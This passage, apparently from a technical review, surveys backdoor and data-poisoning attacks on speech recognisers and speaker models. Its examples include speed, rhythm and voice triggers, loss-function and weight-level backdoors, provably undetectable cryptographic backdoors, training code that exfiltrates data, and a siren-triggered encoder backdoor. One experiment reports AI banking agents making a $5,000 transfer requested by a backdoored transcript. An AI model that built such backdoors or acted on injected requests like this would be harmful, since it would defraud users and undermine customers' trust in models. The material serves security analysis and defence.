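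*Speed Master* attacks speaker identification by changing the playback speed of recordings. Playing a recording at 0.8 times its normal speed makes a four-second sentence last five seconds and lowers its pitch by nearly four semitones. Ye and colleagues also tried a tempo method, which stretches the recording in overlapping pieces to keep the pitch the same. The paper's headline poisoning rate of 0.6% applies only to the speed method, while the tempo method used 2%. Both methods succeeded 98.7% to 99.7% of the time across two datasets and two models.

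The researchers judged sound quality with software rather than listeners. One program scored 974 of 1,000 clean clips above 3 out of 5, compared with 913 after the tempo change and 751 after the speed change. A slow recording heard on its own may still sound normal to someone who has never heard the speaker.

A change in speed is hard to filter out. A filter that removed high frequencies cut one speed-poisoned model's accuracy on clean recordings to 66.8%, but the attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time. This suggests the trigger may survive a telephone line, although Ye and colleagues didn't test one. They played 100 tempo-altered clips in a conference room and recorded them again, and 90% still triggered the attack. They had added simulated echoes and noise during training to prepare the model for the room. An attacker who could only supply data could add these effects only to the poisoned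 clips.

Ye and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to notice because people naturally speak at different speeds. This variation could also be a weakness, because ordinary users who speak slowly might activate the backdoor by accident. The paper gives no false-activation rate for slow speakers.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, change the rhythm of only the speech in a clip. Their software finds the speech, stretches it by duplicating some columns of the spectrogram or squeezes it by merging neighbouring columns, and turns the result back into sound. It then adds silence to keep the clip at its original length, which defeats a simple check of file durations. On an automatic measure of quality, the altered clips scored 2.25 to 2.37, against 2.43 for the originals. Resampling should preserve the rhythm, as should a telephone line unless it drops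 parts of the call, but the researchers tested neither.

The strength of the change matters here too. When Yao and colleagues stretched the speech in 50 training clips to 1.2 times its length, the backdoor worked 11% of the time. With 200 clips, it worked 87% of the time. When they stretched the speech to 1.5 times its length, they reached 87% with 50 clips.

They also attacked emotion recognition, a natural target because a small change in rhythm leaves the emotion recognisable. On a dataset of acted emotional speech, 200 to 250 altered clips gave attack success rates above 99%. Accuracy on clean clips fell by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 in the experiments on commands.

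In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, Cai and colleagues make a recording's loudness rise and fall smoothly by multiplying the sound wave by *A*(*t*) = *a* + *b* sin(2π*nt*/*T*), where *T* is the length of the recording, *n* is the number of cycles, *a* is the average level and *b* is the size of the swing. The multiplier goes from 0.3 to 2.0 and back three times during a recording. Another version slowly varies the frequency instead.

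Cai and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, far more than Speed Master needed, and success rates ranged from 95% to 99%. Thirty volunteers judged 96.6% of the loudness clips and 90.6% of the frequency clips to be natural. In a room test, the average success rates were 81% and 83%. Many phones and recorders automatically even out loudness, which could weaken the loudness trigger, but they didn't measure this effect.

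### Converted and synthetic voices

Voice conversion uses an artificial voice as the trigger, whereas a malicious trainer could use a natural one. In *Fake the Real*, Ye and colleagues found that the trigger didn't depend on one sample of the chosen voice. When they ran the conversion with a different sentence from the same speaker, the backdoor still worked 92% to 99.8% of the time. Ten listeners compared altered clips with the originals and reported nothing abnormal.

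An attacker can use several voices at once, each linked to a different answer, but the model may confuse similar ones. To reduce this confusion, Cai and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between candidate voices and chose those furthest apart. With three voices, this raised success rates from 88–92% to 93–98%. In their room test, a single converted voice worked 80% of the time, compared with 53% for the pitch trigger. A voice's characteristics are spread across many frequencies, so resampling to 16,000 samples per second should do little harm to the trigger.

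*SPBA* replaces voice conversion with a speech language model, which generates new speech from text in the style of a sample recording. The attacker transcribes clean clips and uses the model to generate speech from each transcript in a chosen style, such as a male, female or angry voice. The attacker then gives the generated clips a false label. Ten listeners rated these clips 3.98 out of 5 for quality, close to the 4.12 for genuine speech.

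SPBA needs the fewest poisoned clips when the attacker can also change how the model is trained, which a data supplier cannot do. With three triggers and an algorithm that rebalances the clean and poisoned losses during training, 300 to 360 altered clips in total were enough to attack command recognisers with more than 99% success. With altered data alone, the attack needed 750 to 900 clips and succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. On speaker models, the data-only version with five triggers needed 1,250 to 1,500 clips.

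If any male or angry voice could activate the backdoor, many ordinary users would do so by accident. The model may instead have learned some quality that the synthetic clips share, but SPBA includes no test that would distinguish the two.

*MasterKey* (2023), the only one of these attacks carried out by telephone, targets speaker verification with an optimised trigger that includes characteristics of a speaker's voice and spoken content. Its designers estimated how a call would distort the sound and built that distortion into the trigger, which then worked both over a telephone line and through the air. The success rate was 100% with 15% of the training data poisoned, but only about 50% with 3% poisoned.

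### Comparing the triggers

Different studies use different data and models, so comparing their success rates doesn't show which trigger is best. Yao and colleagues tested several triggers on the same four command recognisers. The table gives their results on the first version of Google's Speech Commands, a public dataset of one-second clips.

| Trigger | Altered clips | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost on clean clips (percentage points) |
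|---|---|---|---|
| Short added sound | 300–350 | 93.6–94.6% | 2.7–3.6 |
| Background noise | 400–450 | 92.5–93.5% | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ultrasound | 400–450 | 93.6–96.4% | 1.2–1.7 |
| Raised pitch with masked sound | 300–400 | 99.8–99.9% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Converted voice | 250–300 | 99.9–100% | 0.5–0.7 |
| Changed rhythm | 150–200 | 99.9–100% | 0.5–0.7 |

Changes to the speech itself succeed more often than added sounds and reduce accuracy on clean clips less. The converted voice and the changed rhythm also need fewer altered clips than any added sound, though the raised pitch needs about as many as the short added sound. But the ranking depends partly on who ran the test. In Cai and colleagues' 2023 experiments on clips from the same dataset, the background-noise trigger succeeded more than 99% of the time with about 240 altered clips, while Yao and colleagues got no more than 93.5% with nearly twice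 as many. Each team also found that its own method compared well with earlier ones. The ultrasound row needs particular caution because the dataset's clips have only 16,000 samples per second, too few to contain ultrasound.

### Changing a sentence instead of a label

Backdoor papers with "speech recognition" in the title often study models that choose one of 10 or 30 commands. A transcription system has to produce a whole sequence of words, and an attacker may want to change one word without affecting the rest.

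Aghakhani and colleagues present VenoMave, which they describe as the first poisoning attack on a speech recognition system. It makes the trained model mistranscribe one particular recording without a trigger, so the attacker needs that recording in advance and has to use it again later. The model would still correctly transcribe another person saying the same word.

The attack targeted a hybrid recogniser, an older design with two parts. A small neural network assigns each short slice of sound to one of 95 states, which are pieces of words, and a search program then finds the most likely sequence of words. Suppose the attacker wants a recording of "382" to be transcribed as "392". The network has to assign the slices that contain "eight" to the states for "nine", in an order the search program will accept. If "eight" lasts six slices, the network has to make six coordinated errors.

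For each slice, the attacker chooses training recordings that contain the desired piece of "nine" and slightly alters their sound. The aim is to surround the target slice with these poisoned slices in the network's internal features. The attacker does this by minimising

‖Φ(*x*) − (1/*P*) Σ Φ(*x*ₚ)‖²

where *x* is the target slice, the *x*ₚ are the *P* poisoned slices and Φ is the part of the network that computes the features. The network's last layer is a linear classifier. If it assigns all the poisoned slices to "nine", it must do the same with any point between them, including the target.

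But the attacker doesn't have the victim's network, whose features change throughout training. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore trained eight substitute networks, altered the recordings to suit all of them, retrained the substitutes on the altered data and repeated the process. This took about seven rounds and a little over three hours.

The attack succeeded on 26 of 30 recordings of single digits. On average it altered 25 seconds of sound, or 0.17% of the training audio. The altered sound was spread over about 388 of the 8,623 training recordings, or 4.5%, so the 0.17% figure is not comparable with the poisoning rates of other attacks. The attack still worked 80% to 87% of the time when the victim's network had a different design from the substitutes. In simulated rooms it worked 33% to 73% of the time.

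The labels stayed correct, and 23 people who transcribed a sample of the altered clips wrote the original words 87% of the time. In a second experiment, on Speech Commands, Aghakhani and colleagues report a success rate of 80%, but their table lists 11 successes in 15 attempts, or 73%.

VenoMave's method doesn't transfer directly to a recogniser such as Whisper, which has no separate states for pieces of words. The probability of a Whisper transcript is the product of the probabilities of the pieces of text that the decoder generates:

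*p*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *x*) = *p*(*w*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁, *x*) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

An attacker could still pair recordings that contain a click with false transcripts. But if the goal is a fixed ten-word sentence and the model gets each word right 95% of the time, it gets the whole sentence right only about 60% of the time. Changing one word is easier, but the click has to change the right word and leave the others alone. The decoder also takes the preceding text into account, so in "turn off the heating" it would more readily replace "off" with "on" than with a word that makes no sense there.

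TrojanModel, a later attack on transcription that Zong and colleagues published in 2023, avoided these problems by changing the model directly, which someone who only supplies recordings cannot do. It inserts hidden behaviour into a recogniser's acoustic model, according to *Speed Master*.

### How far the results apply to commercial systems

The experiments are most relevant to a company that trains its own small command recogniser on outside data. Several teams have attacked such models by poisoning 1% or less of the training data, using many different triggers against both older and newer designs. A manufacturer that buys 20,000 labelled clips from one supplier should assume that the supplier could plant a backdoor.

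The evidence is weaker for voice login. Most of the speaker experiments, including PaddingBack and Speed Master, attack models that identify a speaker from a fixed list of people who were all in the training data, so the attacker can pick one of them as the target label. A bank's customers usually enrol after training, so the training set has no label for them. MasterKey deals with this more realistic case, and its success rate fell by half when the attacker controlled 3% of the data instead of 15%.

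These studies offer very little evidence about large transcription systems. VenoMave's networks were trained on about four hours of audio in the digit experiment and 23 hours in the Speech Commands experiment, whereas Whisper large-v3 was trained on five million hours. Customers of an adaptation service fine-tune a large pretrained recogniser, but none of the experiments did this with poisoned recordings.

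It is also unclear how many more recordings an attacker would have to alter as the training set grows. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the rhythm attack needed 150 to 200 altered clips on the first version of Speech Commands and 250 to 300 on the second, which is 64% larger. This suggests that the attacker needs a roughly constant share of the data, which would make a very large training set hard to poison. But the evidence is limited, because both versions are tiny by commercial standards and the researchers increased the number of clips in steps of 50, which makes the comparison only approximate.

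## Tampering by whoever runs the training

Someone who controls the training program can make sure that the model learns the trigger, while someone who only supplies poisoned recordings has to hope that it does. The person in control can change the loss function so that the backdoor counts for more, or swap labels in memory after the owner has checked the files. They can also choose the random numbers that training starts from, add parts to the network or edit the finished weights.

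### A backdoor in the loss function

Someone outside the provider can also plant a backdoor by tampering with a public code library, without seeing a customer's recordings or the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) built and tested such an attack in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*.

The altered code first computes the normal loss for a batch of examples. It then copies examples from the batch, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's label and computes a second loss. The rest of the program receives a weighted sum of the two:

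*L* = *a* × *L*(main task) + *b* × *L*(backdoor)

In the warehouse cart's training, the code would mix a click into copies of the "go" clips and label the copies "stop". The copies would exist only in memory and disappear when the program moved on to the next batch.

An attacker who can watch the training can try several values of *a* and *b*. A blind attacker cannot, and bad values would leave the model either without the backdoor or poor at its real job. The code therefore sets the values itself. For each loss it computes the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. It then picks the values of *a* and *b*, neither of them negative and together adding up to 1, that minimise

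‖*a* ∇*L*(main task) + *b* ∇*L*(backdoor)‖²

Automatic weighting usually gives the task with the larger gradient the smaller weight, which keeps that task from dominating training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on a model that read handwritten two-digit numbers, with one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. With automatic weighting, the model scored 96.0% on ordinary images and at least 95.2% on each trigger, compared with 94.5% and at least 93.1% with fixed, equal weights.

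The attack also worked on larger tasks. A model that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories kept its accuracy of 65.3%, but labelled 99% of images containing the trigger as "hen". Another model normally counted the faces in a photograph, but changing a single pixel made it identify four particular people instead, with 62% accuracy. A third classified film reviews as positive or negative, and it labelled 98% of reviews containing the name "Ed Wood" as positive. Nobody has to add that trigger, because reviewers write the name themselves.

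A careful reader of the code could find the change, but automated tests as they stood in 2020 probably would not, because those in three popular libraries checked only that the loss had the right shape, not that its value was correct. Checking the value is difficult because results vary with the hardware and with random choices during training. The attack's extra computation also slows training, but the code can hide much of the delay by waiting until the model is nearly finished and then attacking only one batch in ten.

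Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test their method on speech models. It needs one function that adds the trigger and another that changes the label, and both are easy to write for a command recogniser. For transcription, the second function would have to produce a false transcript for each recording. One of the three libraries, Transformers, now also provides Whisper, so an attacker could target speech developers in the same way.

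### Labels changed while the owner watches the data

*Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a backdoor that needs no trigger in the sound. The paper assumes that the owner monitors the recordings and the attacker cannot alter them. During training, the attacker can still change the labels and the numbers that the network computes.

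Each neuron in a network produces a number that varies from one recording to the next. The attacker picks a few neurons near the output, records their values for ordinary speech and chooses one that occurs rarely, perhaps once in 1,000 recordings. After every two rounds of normal training, the code runs an attack round that forces the chosen neurons to that value and changes every label to one person, such as a bank's senior administrator. The model learns to connect the value with the administrator. After training, this backdoor causes the model to identify anyone whose speech happens to produce the value as the administrator.

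On two small speaker-recognition networks, 0.13% to 0.85% of recordings activated the backdoor, and the networks always identified those recordings as the attacker's chosen person. Xu and colleagues rank this 100% success rate above PaddingBack's 99.7%. That comparison is misleading because a PaddingBack attacker decides when to use the trigger, while this backdoor's 100% applies only to the one recording in every 118 to 770 that activates it. An impostor trying to log in might need hundreds of attempts, and most services would lock the account first. An attacker with a copy of the model could do better by testing recordings privately and keeping one that works.

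The attack is also easier to notice because it fires at random. At a bank with 10,000 voice logins a day, the model would identify at least 13 customers a day as the same administrator.

The attacker in the experiments was one of ten participants in each round of federated learning, not the provider as in the scenario. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a central server averages the results. A provider controls the whole training job, so the attack should be at least as easy for it.

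### A backdoor triggered by one person's voice

Most backdoor attacks require someone to supply the trigger once the model is in use. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London trained speech models to misbehave whenever a chosen person speaks. Earlier attackers used voice conversion to make a recording sound like a particular speaker. Here the target triggers the backdoor by talking, so the attacker needs no access to the microphone or the audio file. The attacker does need some public recordings of the target and access to the fine-tuning, which a dishonest provider or an insider would have.

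A speech recogniser learns to produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, so information about the voice is of little use for this task. The encoder's output still contains that information. Even in a model that had not gone through the attack's first phase, a simple linear classifier could use this output to identify the target's speech with about 98% accuracy.

The first phase makes this information more prominent. The attacker attaches a temporary output layer to the encoder and trains it to name the speaker, using audiobook recordings by 251 readers. The training objective is

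*L* = *L*(transcription) + *λL*(speaker)

where *λ* sets how much the speaker task counts. The attacker then removes the extra layer, so the model's architecture looks the same as before. This phase doesn't involve the target.

In the second phase, the attacker fine-tunes the model on clips of the target labeled with the attacker's text and clips of other people labeled with normal transcripts. The training objective is the same two-part sum as in ordinary data poisoning, but the target's voice replaces the added click. The target says something different in each clip, so the voice is the most consistent feature that separates the two groups. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real recordings of the target and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. The attack on Whisper-medium succeeded 72.6% of the time with the real recordings alone and 90.2% with the cloned speech added.

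A transcript doesn't show the trigger because it leaves out the voice, but it does show the payload. In the main test, the payload was the sentence "I am hacked", which replaced whatever the target had said. An operator reading the logs would see that sentence but would have to listen to the recording to find out whether somebody had really said it.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The table shows results for Whisper-medium, NVIDIA's recogniser Parakeet and two of Alibaba's audio language models, averaged over three training runs. FLEURS is a public speech benchmark that was not part of the attack's training data.

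| Model | Success on Dench's voice | False activations, other public figures | False activations, FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.7%, 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 5.9%, 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 9.9%, 26.3% |

The attack was much more precise on the two dedicated recognisers than on the Qwen models, which inserted the payload into about a fifth to a quarter of the FLEURS recordings, often enough for any customer to notice.

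Success rates varied considerably between runs and between actors. The Whisper-medium figure has a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points, which puts the weakest of the three runs at about 74%. For four other actors, average success on Whisper-medium ranged from 49.9% for Dev Patel to 67.7% for Michael Sheen. The larger Whisper model was more vulnerable, with success rates of 70.7% to 96.0% for the same four actors.

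People who sound like the target can also activate the backdoor. When Krčo and colleagues tested the 16 voices closest to Naomi Watts's, Whisper-medium produced the payload on 10.9% of the clips. With Dench as the target, the rate was 2.8% on Whisper-medium and 7.2% on the larger Whisper model.

Whisper-medium also became worse at ordinary transcription. Its word error rate rose from 3.5% to 4.2% on audiobooks and from 12.5% to 16.2% on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, and nearly doubled on FLEURS. OpenAI's original model is public, so a customer could run both versions on the same recordings and see the difference. That would be a reason to suspect tampering but not proof of it, because honest fine-tuning can also make a model worse at speech unlike its new training data. Parakeet's error rate rose by no more than 1.6 percentage points on any of the three tests, which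 would be easier to overlook.

Background noise and echoes reduced the success rate on Whisper-medium only to between 81% and 84%. Telephone audio lowered it further, to an average of 53.2%. The standard deviation across the three results was 49 points, so one must have been close to zero and another close to 100. An attacker targeting a call centre would therefore have to test the model on telephone audio before delivering it.

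#### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

In another experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to add a request for a $5,000 transfer to the end of its transcripts of Dench's speech. It added the request for 93.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other people's. They then gave the altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer 47.9% of the time, GPT-4o 57.3%, Claude Sonnet 70.8% and Claude Opus 82.3%.

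These rates count only transcripts that already contained the request. Across all clips, including those on which the backdoor failed, Dench's speech would lead to a transfer roughly 45% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for the transfer, which don't match the averages in its results.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* that the request seemed to the agents to come straight from the user. That makes it harder to catch than an instruction hidden in a web page or an email, which an agent has reason to distrust. GPT-4o is an old model, and current agents might behave differently. But a more capable agent has no better way to tell what Dench really said if it receives only the transcript. Asking her to confirm the payment on a screen would help.

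#### What control of the training added

Krčo and colleagues also tried skipping the first phase and doing the same total amount of training in the second. This is close to ordinary data poisoning, because it needs only recordings with false labels. The one-phase model inserted the fixed sentence 84.9% of the time, about as often as the two-phase model in the same comparison (83.5%), but its backdoor was less well hidden. Its word error rate on audiobooks was 5.4%, compared with 4.2% for the two-phase model, and its backdoor activated falsely on 2.5% of other people's clips, compared with none for the two-phase model.

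The first phase mattered more for a subtler payload, in which the model had to transcribe Dench correctly except for adding or removing a "not" to reverse her meaning. Only one or two words in each transcript were false, so the attackers changed the loss function to give those words much more weight, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. The model made the intended change in 35.0% of suitable clips, compared with 12.6% without the first phase. The model with this payload was also less accurate on everyone else's speech, with a word error rate of 19.7% on FLEURS.

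An experiment on the models' internals helps explain the benefit. The researchers took 16 clips on which only the two-phase model produced the payload. When they copied a single late encoder layer from that model into the one-phase model, the payload appeared on 12 of the 16. The first phase had evidently changed how the encoder represented voices, and the backdoor used that change.

#### Clean fine-tuning and disguised voices

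Further fine-tuning on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper-medium. It cut the attack's success rate from 55.4% for Dev Patel and 66.4% for Naomi Watts to 2.3% or less, even when the clean data contained none of their speech. Whisper customers are therefore most at risk if they deploy the delivered model without training it further.

Qwen2.5-Omni 3B kept more of its backdoor. After fine-tuning on the parliamentary speeches, the attack's success rate fell from 41.8% to 19.2% for Patel, but only from 50.9% to 45.7% for Watts. Adding correctly labelled recordings of the target removed the backdoor completely, but a customer who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger wouldn't know whose recordings to add.

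Krčo and colleagues also tested software that disguises a speaker's voice before the audio reaches the model. It reduced the attack's success rate for the same two people to 12.9% or less. However, an attacker who controls training and knows which defence to expect can often prepare the model so that the attack still works.

### What a test of the finished model can prove

The backdoored Whisper made extra mistakes, but a better attack might leave no such sign. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines how well a dishonest training service could, in principle, hide a backdoor. The attacker delivers a model and keeps a secret key, which lets them change the model's answer by making a small change to the input.

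"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h*′ a backdoored one. A tester is any program *A* that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its running time must be polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such tester, the difference

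|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. In practice, when *n* is large enough, no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing. With query access, the tester can only send inputs and look at the answers. With access to the weights, it receives a complete description of the model, so undetectability is much harder for the attacker to achieve.

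#### Hiding from queries

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for every training procedure, there is a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only query the model. They assume only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The construction uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model and divides each input into three parts: ordinary content *w*, the attacker's desired answer *y* and a space *σ* for a signature. The backdoored model then works as follows:

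*h*′(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *y* if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise

In a speaker-verification model, *y* could mean "accept". An attacker could inaudibly store a 512-bit signature in the last binary digits of 512 of the 16,000 numbers in a second of audio. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one recording on which the backdoored and honest models disagree. Seeing earlier triggered recordings would not help them create new ones.

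Hiding the signature in the last digits of the audio data would work only for files that arrive unchanged. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker, sending it over a telephone line or applying lossy compression would destroy the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate small disturbances, but they did not test audio.

An engineer with access to the weights might also notice the signature checker. The researchers show that one type of checker fits into a network only four layers deep, which could make it harder to notice, but they do not prove that it stays hidden.

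#### Hiding in the weights

The result for testers who can read the weights covers much simpler models. These have one hidden layer with random, fixed weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. In the main version, each hidden neuron computes a cosine.

The attacker runs the correct training program on the customer's own data but replaces only the random numbers, using ones that look random but share a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts each cosine the model computes by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Distinguishing these numbers from properly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which the proof assumes even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently.

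Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input. It relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, a problem known as sparse principal component analysis. In the cosine version, anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The signature construction avoids this weakness.

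Whisper has many layers, and training changes all of them, so this theorem doesn't cover it. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in the weights of such a model.

Another theorem shows that a backdoor can survive a customer's fine-tuning. An attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but its gradient is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then changes nothing. The customer would probably notice, though, because the model would never improve with training.

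#### Why poisoned labels cannot hide as well

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get this kind of secrecy. If a training procedure can learn from labelled examples when to activate the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model to learn.

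Kaneko tested this on four text language models. With a simple secret rule, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a cryptographic problem, both were at chance, about 50%. Cryptographic secrecy therefore requires some other kind of access, such as control of the random numbers or the weights. A training provider has this access, but a transcription contractor usually does not.

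In practice, a defender may never get enough triggered examples to use this result. A customer who suspects nothing has none at all.

#### What this means for a customer

Suppose a bank receives a speaker-verification model and can test it only by sending it recordings. If one-way functions exist, no feasible number of recordings can prove that the model has no backdoor. The method for planting a backdoor with digital signatures doesn't depend on the model's task, so it should work for transcription too, although Goldwasser and colleagues state their definitions for models that output a single answer or score.

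Testing can still expose less sophisticated attacks. A company worried that its chief executive could be targeted could run recordings of that person through a new recogniser, which would probably reveal a backdoor activated by their voice. The theorems also don't prove that inspecting a large speech model's weights must fail, or that any provider has ever built such a backdoor.

Checking the data and the program isn't enough, because a provider could prove that it ran the right code on the right recordings and still have chosen the random numbers dishonestly. The customer would also have to supply those numbers or get proof that they were random.

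### Training code that smuggles data out

A malicious training program can also steal the recordings it trains on. An attacker who controls the machine can copy them directly. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, considered a harder case, in which the attacker writes the code but the customer runs it in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Only the finished model leaves that environment, so the code hides the data inside the model.

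If the attacker will later get the weights, the training code can write data directly into them. Models usually work just as well when the last few binary digits of each weight change, so the code can replace those digits with compressed training data. It can also add a term to the loss that pushes the weights to encode the data. The customer could mistake this term for regularisation, a standard penalty that discourages overly complex models.

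If the attacker can only query the model, the code adds artificial examples to the training set, with labels that encode the secret data. The model memorises these examples while learning its real task. Later, the attacker submits the same artificial inputs and reads the data from the model's answers. Many training programs create extra examples for legitimate reasons, so this step may not look suspicious either.

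Song and colleagues built a text classifier whose weights leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. They also recovered 17 complete training photographs from a model that classified faces as male or female, using only queries whose answers revealed one bit each.

Their experiments covered images and text, so they don't establish how well the methods work on speech models. Large recognisers do have room to store a lot of data. A model with 1.5 billion weights, about the size of the largest Whisper, could hold 1.5 billion bits if the code used one bit per weight. That is enough for 26 hours of recordings at 16,000 bits per second, a rate at which compressed speech is intelligible, or for transcripts of many more hours.

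Recovering data through queries would be much slower. Each answer from a model that recognises ten commands can reveal three bits, so an attacker would need more than 5,000 queries to recover one second of speech, but only about 270 for a 100-character transcript. A transcription model returns whole sentences, so each query might leak much more.

Customers are most exposed when they train on private recordings with someone else's code and then share the model. A hospital might cut the training machine off from the internet to protect recordings of its patients' consultations, then publish a model that contains some of them.

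## Backdoors inherited from pretrained speech models

A company that builds a voice login or a call transcriber usually downloads a pretrained speech encoder instead of training its own, then trains a small model on top of it for its task. Other companies download the same encoder for emotion recognition, translation or spoken commands. Anyone who alters the encoder before these companies download it can affect all of their products.

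The attackers described so far knew which labels their target model would use. The attack on the warehouse cart, for example, required knowing that the command recogniser would have a "stop" label. The publisher of an altered encoder can't target a particular label, because they don't know whether a customer's model will classify commands, speakers or emotions. But all of these models depend on the encoder's output, so a trigger that makes that output useless will cause any of them to fail, whatever its task.

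An attacker may not need any data. *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2023) exploits layers that skip some of their input to save computation. Skipping can make one signal look like another, as a wheel on film can seem to turn backwards. The attack uses this error to make a harmless input look like something else inside the model, and it also works on all models fine-tuned from the altered one. However, the attacker has to prepare a separate change for each recording, which requires control of the audio file.

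### How FAB alters an encoder

A sound that anyone can play near a microphone is a more practical trigger. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) uses a siren in its attack, the Foundation Acoustic model Backdoor (FAB). The attacker downloads a clean encoder, trains it a little further, uploads the altered version to a model hub and waits for developers to use it.

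That extra training has two goals, each with its own loss:

*L* = *κ* × *L*(backdoor) + *L*(clean)

The number *κ* sets the weight given to the backdoor, and Yun and colleagues used 1,000. Each batch contained 32 clean recordings and a copy of each with the siren mixed in.

The backdoor loss is the cosine distance between two lists of numbers:

*L*(backdoor) = 1 − cos(*o*, *v*)

Here *o* is the encoder's output for a recording with the siren, and *v* is a fixed target, a list of all ones. The loss is zero when *o* points in the same direction as *v*. Once training brings the loss close to zero, "go" with a siren and "stop" with a siren produce nearly the same output, so later layers have little information to distinguish them. Random target lists worked almost as well as all ones, with word error rates of 92% to 97% when the siren was present.

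Yun and colleagues applied this loss to the fourth of the encoder's 12 main layers. Some customers use only the last layer's output, while others use a weighted mix of all the layers. Damage at the fourth layer spreads to all the later ones, so it affects both groups. When the researchers targeted the last layer instead, a speaker-identification model still recognised the speaker in 74.3% of recordings with the siren, because it could rely on the undamaged layers. Finding the right layer took some trial and error, since targeting the third hardly worked.

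The clean loss is harder to compute because the attacker lacks part of the original training setup. The two encoders in the study, HuBERT and WavLM, learn from speech without transcripts. Their developers first sort short slices of sound into groups with similar features. They then hide parts of each recording and train the encoder to predict which group each hidden slice belongs to. The probability it gives to group *c* for slice *t* is

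*p*(*c*) = exp(sim(*Ao*ₜ, *e*꜀)/*τ*) / Σ exp(sim(*Ao*ₜ, *e*ⱼ)/*τ*)

where *o*ₜ is the encoder's output for the slice, *e*꜀ is a list of numbers that represents group *c*, sim measures similarity and *τ* is a fixed scaling factor. The sum runs over all groups *j*. The matrix *A* converts the output into the same form as the group lists. Customers don't need *A* or the group lists, so publishers often keep them private.

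To work without the original training data or the private parts, Yun and colleagues ran about 115 hours of other recordings through the honest encoder and grouped its outputs with k-means, a standard clustering method. They used the centres of the groups in place of the missing list *e*꜀, gave each slice the label of its nearest centre, and left out *A*. The attack worked about as well as one with access to both the original data and all the private parts. The substitute recordings were audiobooks, like the original training data, and an attacker with less similar speech might do worse. The amount of speech also mattered, as the siren caused a word error rate of 81.6% with half the recordings but only 25.4% with a quarter.

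### What the siren did to nine tasks

Yun and colleagues used the altered HuBERT to build models for nine tasks. They inserted the siren at a random point in each test recording, at a tenth of the speech's power. The table compares the results with those from a HuBERT without the backdoor.

| Task and measure | Honest encoder, no siren | Honest encoder, siren | Altered encoder, no siren | Altered encoder, siren |
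|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Recognising individual speech sounds, error rate | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Recognising the speaker's intent, accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| English-to-German translation, BLEU score (higher is better) | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
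| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Working out who spoke when, error rate | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

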